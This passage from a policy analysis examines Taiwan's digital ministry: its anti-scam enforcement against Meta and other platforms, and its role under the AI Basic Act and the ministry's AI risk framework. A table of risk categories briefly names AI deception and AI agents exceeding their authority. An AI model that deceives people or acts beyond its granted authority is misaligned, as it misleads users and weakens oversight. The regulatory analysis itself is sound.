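The fines for 2025 came to NT$18.5 million (roughly US$600,000), a small sum for Meta. The August fine was a tenth of the maximum for late removal. The threat of repeated or larger fines, along with bad publicity, probably matters more to the company than the money it has paid so far.

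### Fewer advertisements, but not necessarily less fraud

MODA's scans show a steep fall in the advertisements it was looking for.

| Advertisements found per week | Highest week, 2024 | Average to September 2025 | Average, December 2025 | Average to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk investment | 77,484 | 837 | 1,749 | 237 |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 1,685 | 2,278 | 382 |

MODA's April 2026 report describes both falls as 99 per cent. This exaggerates the decline because it compares the worst single week with an average, and the numbers rose in late 2025 before falling again. But the decline is still too large for the choice of weeks to explain fully. Identity checks have probably made these advertisements harder to buy, although scammers may also have learned to avoid the scans.

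Reports from the public and government agencies, by contrast, have increased. The platform received 345,731 reports in its first year, or about 29,000 a month. From October 2025 to February 2026, the average was about 55,000 a month. By 17 July 2026, the total had passed one million, and more than 500,000 scam advertisements and messages had been taken down, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. That implies over 80,000 reports a month since February.

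Part of the increase must come from wider use of the platform, since more people have downloaded the app and local governments have joined. Scams may also have moved from paid advertisements to ordinary posts, fake accounts and private messages, where the public can report them but the advertising scans may miss them. MODA's priorities for 2026 fit this explanation, since it has asked platforms to warn users about suspicious links, friend requests and private messages.

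The companies remove far more advertisements than MODA reports to them. At a press conference in September 2026, Meta said it had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. TikTok said it had removed 45,063 in a six-month period in response to reports from the authorities. LINE had acted against 142,006 accounts since November 2024, and its automated systems handled such cases in under an hour. Google gave worldwide totals rather than figures for Taiwan. Removal figures are hard to interpret because a high number can mean better detection or more scams.

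None of these figures measures how much money people lost, and one victim who transfers their savings can lose more than thousands of people who scroll past a fake advertisement. In June 2025 Premier Cho was still calling for closer monitoring of escalating financial fraud, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan fines Meta, demands stronger anti-scam measures* (2025).

The evidence is better for scams that use prepaid game credit, because the authorities count fraud cases instead of advertisements. Cases fell from 7,163 in 2023 to 1,895 in 2024. MODA had pressed game companies to add one-time passwords and watch for unusual purchases. Companies also introduced a way to lock cards online and a delay before credit reaches an account. These two measures had blocked more than NT$346 million by February 2026.

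Criminal groups, however, switched to payment codes at convenience stores after the government tightened control of virtual bank accounts used by payment companies, according to MODA's October 2025 report. MODA responded by adding the codes to a system that investigators use to trace payments. The system has cut the time needed to freeze suspect money from 7–30 days to 1–3 days.

Two other tools deal with scams outside advertising. Government agencies can send text messages from the number 111, which helps people recognise official messages. Each text starts with the last three digits of the recipient's phone number and the name of the agency. By the end of 2025, more than 600 agencies had used the service to send over 100 million messages. MODA also uses Domain Name System blocking, which stops internet providers from directing users to known scam sites. Phishing domains imitate real sites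 to steal information, and LINE has worked with Taiwan's domain registry and three telecom companies to take down more than 1,500 of them within 24 hours.

### Wrongful removal and dependence on Meta

The short deadline and large fine give platforms a reason to remove any doubtful advertisement. Leaving up a scam could cost a platform NT$25 million, while removing a lawful advertisement costs it little more than one customer's fee. The risk to free speech is greatest when the advertisement concerns a politician, who may benefit from calling satire or criticism an impersonation.

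The system has some protection against this, because the disclosure duties apply to paid advertisements and MODA asks for confirmation before it acts on a public report. By the end of February 2026, the people impersonated or the responsible agencies had confirmed 301,440 of 623,007 reports, just under half. Some of the others may have been duplicates or still awaiting an answer, but MODA was clearly not treating every complaint as proof. A quick, independent appeal would better protect advertisers whose business depends on Facebook.

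Taiwan's dependence on foreign companies is harder to deal with. All four operators covered by the act are foreign, and they control the detection systems and most of the data. In May 2025 a legislator asked Huang, "Just how unequal is our relationship with Meta?" The act gives the ministry some leverage through local representatives, transparency reports and fines, but it is less useful when a platform removes too much.

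In June 2026, Meta suspended large numbers of accounts in Taiwan, including those of politicians and other public figures. Huang Kuo-chang, chairman of the opposition Taiwan People's Party, and its founder, Ko Wen-je, mocked MODA as Meta's customer service centre. Lin contacted Meta's Asia-Pacific management directly. According to Newtalk, he said the company had agreed to restore accounts in the way MODA proposed, and that nearly 90 per cent of the wrongly suspended accounts known to the ministry were back by 4 p.m. on 17 June.

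Lin then answered his critics on Facebook. He pointed out that Hung Yu-hsiang, a legislator from the same party, wanted MODA to open a channel for reporting suspensions and take the cases to Meta together. He argued that the party was ridiculing the ministry as a customer service centre while asking it to act like one. He wrote that MODA was busy solving the problem while the People's Party mocked the ministry.

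The party replied that a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party had also criticised MODA's supervision of platforms, and said it would propose a law to protect users of large platforms. Its caucus leader, Chen Ching-lung, said Lin should get Meta to set up a transparent appeals process with reasonable time limits. Lin had exposed an inconsistency, and his intervention seems to have helped many users quickly. But Chen's demand addressed the larger problem, because a user who loses an account should not need a minister to call Meta.

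## The ministry's role under the AI Basic Act

Unlike the anti-fraud act, the AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法), which covers AI in general, does not let MODA fine companies. MODA guided the bill to passage, but the law put the NSTC in charge. MODA's job is to classify AI risks and help other ministries write rules for them.

### From the NSTC's draft to law

Legislators proposed AI laws well before the government did. Hsu Yu-jen and other legislators put forward the first bill in May 2019, according to the legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin. The Taiwan People's Party proposed another in September 2022. The NSTC started work on the government's version in 2024 and held a public consultation from 15 July to 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

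On 26 February 2025 the Executive Yuan told MODA, then under Huang, to take over the bill. The government's draft already assigned MODA to classify AI risks, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, and the ministry began that work while legislators were still holding hearings.

Huang's main interest in the law was data. In June 2025 he told legislators that the AI training corpus would be a cornerstone of the law and stressed the need for good data governance (TVBS News, *Taiwan to release sovereign AI language dataset within month*, 2025). The cabinet approved the bill on 28 August, four days before he left office.

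Lin therefore had to get the bill through a legislature where the opposition had a majority. He wanted to keep it a basic law, which in Taiwan sets out principles for the government and leaves detailed rights and duties to other laws. In its October 2025 report to the legislature, MODA promised to seek support from every party for a bill of this kind.

Some disagreed that principles were enough. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported disputes over whether the act should penalise AI developers or users, and whether naming a competent authority, the body that carries out a law, would limit the government's flexibility too early. Some also complained that nobody had assessed the likely effects of regulation. MODA and the NSTC advised against some provisions, but the opposition majority kept the disputed clauses through the final vote.

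The legislature passed the act on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. It took effect the same day. The act names the NSTC as the competent authority (Focus Taiwan, *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare*, 2025) and contains no penalties.

The choice of the NSTC over MODA, which had led the bill for ten months, is less of a demotion for MODA than it could seem, because Article 2 leaves each matter to the ministry already responsible for it. Neither body can use the act to take over the regulation of hospitals or banks.

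### What the act requires

The act has 20 articles, most of which impose duties on the government rather than on companies. It defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment.

Article 4 sets out seven principles: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. The privacy principle includes collecting as little personal data as possible, and the transparency principle calls for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output.

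The government must also fund AI within its means, publish yearly reports on the results, and help people who lose their jobs because of AI find work. Agencies that use AI must assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls. Under Article 11, officials must favour new technology and services when laws conflict over a new technology, as long as the seven principles allow it.

The act is stricter about high-risk AI. Under Article 17, the government must make clear who is responsible when such a system causes harm and set up a means of redress, compensation or insurance. Research and development is exempt until someone tests a system in real conditions or uses it to provide a product or service.

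Only two articles name MODA. Article 5 requires it and other agencies to provide or recommend ways of testing AI, which the AI Evaluation Center already helps to do. The article also requires warnings on products that a ministry considers high-risk after consulting MODA. Article 16 requires MODA to produce a risk classification framework that fits international standards and to help other ministries use it.

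| Body | Main tasks under the act |
|---|---|
| NSTC | Acts as competent authority and provides staff for the national AI strategy committee |
| National AI strategy committee | Coordinates policy and sets the national AI development outline |
| MODA | Writes the risk framework, offers testing methods and advises on high-risk products |
| Ministry or commission responsible for each industry | Identifies high-risk uses, writes rules, and restricts or bans uses where the law requires |

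Ministries have until January 2028, two years after the act took effect, to bring their laws and procedures into line with it. Until then, a ministry whose existing rules do not cover a problem must consult the NSTC and apply the act's general provisions. A ministry that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

### How the risk framework works

MODA sent its draft framework to the Executive Yuan in March 2026, but approval took longer than Lin wanted. On 21 May he told his staff to press the cabinet to approve it by the end of the month, according to 數位發展部's *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a meeting of senior ministry officials. He also asked them to balance AI development and regulation. MODA issued the framework on 7 July, and it took effect immediately.

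The framework divides the risks of civilian AI into three classes with 20 subcategories. It excludes military uses.

| Class of risk | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the system's technical design | 8 | Security holes, decisions nobody can explain, unfair discrimination, dangerous capabilities such as deception |
| Problems of operation and human use after deployment | 6 | Excessive trust in AI, illegal content, fraud using deepfakes, AI agents that exceed their authority |
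| Effects on society and the environment | 6 | Concentration of power, poorer jobs, heavy energy use, manipulation of public opinion |

A ministry first lists how the industries it oversees use AI or plan to, then identifies the risks of each use, assesses how serious they are, and decides how to respond. MODA supplies a checklist for recording the results and plans to review the list of risks regularly.

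Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan. The Financial Supervisory Commission, which regulates banks, would first record what the model does, what data it uses and whom it affects. Those affected include the applicants, the loan officers, the bank and the developer.

The commission would then check the model against all 20 subcategories. If the bank trained it on past lending decisions, the model might treat some groups unfairly because earlier loan officers did. The bank might be unable to explain why the model rejected someone. It might mishandle applicants' financial data, or its staff might accept the model's score without checking it. Other risks, such as generating illegal images, would not apply to a model that produces only a credit score.

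Next, the commission would ask whether any of these risks could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. MODA's examples of serious harm include refusing a person credit with no explanation or chance to appeal, and shutting a group out of basic financial services. The commission would therefore have good reason to call the lending model high-risk.

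At this stage the commission has to ignore existing safeguards. A bank that has an employee review every rejection would get the same risk rating as a bank that relies on the model alone. The commission considers safeguards in the last step, when it checks whether current laws and procedures deal with each risk fully, partly or not at all.

If the commission found gaps, it could encourage banks to agree on a code of conduct or require them to explain rejections. It could also require an outside audit before a bank uses a model. Because the model is high-risk, the commission would have to require a warning and settle who pays when the model causes harm. A ban would need a basis in the commission's own laws and a finding that current technology could not control the risk.

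MODA makes none of these decisions. Its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* leaves "ultimate power and responsibility" with the authority for each field, which has to turn the framework into binding rules. A bank can learn from the framework what the commission may worry about, but it has no new legal duty until the commission acts. Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, therefore describes MODA's framework as a rulebook for government agencies.

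Taiwan's framework sorts the kinds of harm AI can cause and leaves each ministry to decide which uses to permit, restrict or ban. The European Union's AI Act instead sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and sets stricter rules for each higher level, as the legal scholar 郭戎晉 explains in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*.

The method suits a lending model because one regulator can examine one use and identify the people it affects. It works less well for the third class of risks. A single chatbot may have little effect on employment or electricity demand, but thousands of AI products together could have a large one, and ministries that fill in a separate form for each use could easily miss it.

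The test for high-risk AI is also broad, because serious harm only has to be possible and the checklist has no separate place to record how likely it is. Almost any tool used in a hospital could conceivably be involved in a serious accident, so ministries will need to use judgement. If they apply the test too literally, the high-risk label could cover so many products that it stops being useful.

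### The premier's committee and the NSTC's outline

The national AI strategy committee that Cho announced on 21 May 2026 meets one of the act's requirements, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). It stands above the ministries, and its members must include academics, ministers, local government heads, and representatives of industry and civic groups.

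At its first meeting, on 23 June, the committee adopted a vision of sovereign AI based on local data and democratic values. It chose to demonstrate this vision in education, medicine, finance and justice, the Central News Agency reported. Cho said he wanted Taiwan, already known for manufacturing, to become a model for the good use of AI, according to 三立新聞網.

Mistakes in these fields can also do serious damage. MODA's examples of severe harm include wrong diagnoses, biased school admissions and unexplained refusals of credit. The government therefore plans to promote AI in some of the areas where the technology most needs rules, and the health ministry and the financial regulator may have to write their rules well before the 2028 deadline.

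The committee must also review the national AI development outline, the government-wide plan that the NSTC is drafting. Because the NSTC writes the outline, it has more influence than MODA over the general direction of policy. MODA can still shape the details because ministries must follow its framework when they write rules.

The committee could settle disputes that neither body has the authority to resolve, such as which ministry should handle a product used in several industries. But the act requires only one ordinary meeting a year, with extra meetings for emergencies, so much of the coordination will depend on the NSTC's staff and on how much time the premier spends on it.

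### Impact assessments and the data bill

When legislators passed the act, they also adopted a resolution asking for three assessments, due within three months, of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. They told MODA to work with the NSTC and the education and health ministries, under the supervision of the cabinet minister responsible for science and technology, and asked for the reports to be made public.

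MODA told the legislature in an April 2026 report that it had consulted experts and other ministries and completed the assessments, but it gave no date for publishing them. Publication matters because one complaint during the debate had been the lack of impact assessments, and outsiders cannot judge the assessments without seeing them.

Legislators had also asked MODA to consider a permanent system for checking these effects. The ministry said it would offer technical advice and help other agencies add AI to the risk assessments they already carry out. This avoids duplicating work, but it could leave nobody responsible for assessing the combined effects. For example, a school might assess how an AI tutor affects pupils' privacy, while nobody studies how AI companions, tutors and social media together affect children.

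The data bill has moved more slowly. Article 13 of the act requires the government to set up ways of opening, sharing and reusing data. MODA's draft law on promoting innovative uses of data (促進資料創新利用發展條例) would provide many of them. The bill would raise the quality of open government data and encourage agencies and companies to share more of theirs. It also covers "data altruism", under which people or organisations volunteer data for the public good.

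The public could comment on the draft from 16 June to 15 August 2025. MODA's April 2026 report says the draft went to the cabinet on 31 October 2025, while MODA's page on the bill gives March 2026. The ministry may have sent a revised version, but neither source explains the difference. The bill was still a draft in late October 2026.

On 16 October, MODA met the culture ministry, the Intellectual Property Office, publishers and AI companies. Deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu proposed getting AI companies to set up a way of paying for the data they use, 蕃新聞 reported. He also said the government would not force private owners to provide data for free. MODA has not decided the rates, how to divide the money or when payments would begin.

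At a hearing in July, a representative of Taipei's magazine publishers suggested that publishers list their content on a platform where AI companies could pay to use it. The platform would disclose the licence terms and the sources of training data. The Intellectual Property Office is preparing separate guidelines on copyright and generative AI, so the data bill alone will not settle what developers may copy.

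### Criticisms of the act

The act's most obvious weakness is its lack of penalties. A company can ignore all seven principles without being fined. In February 2026, Chang described the act as giving ethical standards legal status and pushing ministries to write the specific laws that must follow. On this view, the act's value depends largely on whether and how the ministries write those laws.

Supporters of a basic law can reply that Taiwan already punishes many harmful uses of AI under other laws. MODA fined Meta without using the AI Basic Act, and a bank that leaks customers' data can break privacy law whether or not it used AI. A general fine for breaching a principle such as "human autonomy" would be hard to apply fairly, because companies could not easily tell what the principle required.

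This is a good argument against fining companies under the principles themselves, but a less convincing defence of the gaps between existing laws. Someone harmed by a high-risk system may have to wait for the relevant ministry to decide who is liable, and the act provides no compensation if the ministry is late.

Responsibility for regulating AI is also spread across the NSTC, the premier's committee, MODA and every ministry that oversees an industry. The case for this arrangement is that a health regulator knows more about hospitals than MODA does, while a shared framework should help officials describe risks in the same way. On a visit to the United States in September 2026, Hou presented cooperation between ministries, companies, researchers and civil society as a strength of Taiwan's approach, according to 報新聞.

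General-purpose products are the hardest case because they fall partly within the remit of several authorities. People can ask the same chatbot about a rash, a loan and a lawsuit. One authority might call it high-risk while another does nothing. Ministries must consult MODA before requiring warnings, so MODA could notice the inconsistency, but it cannot overrule them.

It is also unclear how responsibility is divided among companies. Chang Jung-kuei, vice-chairman of a software industry association, argued at the July hearing that the law needed to distinguish among model developers, service providers, deployers and users. A small company that adapts a foreign model may be unable to explain how the developer trained it. Rules that place every duty on the last company in the chain would especially burden Taiwanese software firms.

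MODA's framework reflects concern about overregulation throughout. Ministries should consider what the public would lose by not adopting AI, and choose measures in proportion to the risk. On the checklist, officials are to record whether a new rule might hold back innovation. 郭戎晉 raises a related difficulty with comprehensive AI laws, the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they understand it, it may be too widespread to change easily.

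Taiwan's approach lets ministries learn from particular uses of AI before they write strict rules. They may wait too long, especially since the same government is promoting the AI industry. Hou responds that people adopt only technology they trust, so safety helps AI spread. This is often true of products whose faults customers can see, but less reliably so when the person harmed is not the customer, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

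In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced models. A cabinet spokesperson responded that AI remained an important global trend and that Taiwan would continue its AI building programme, according to *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026). The NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, said the government would take two years to put risk management and data governance in place.
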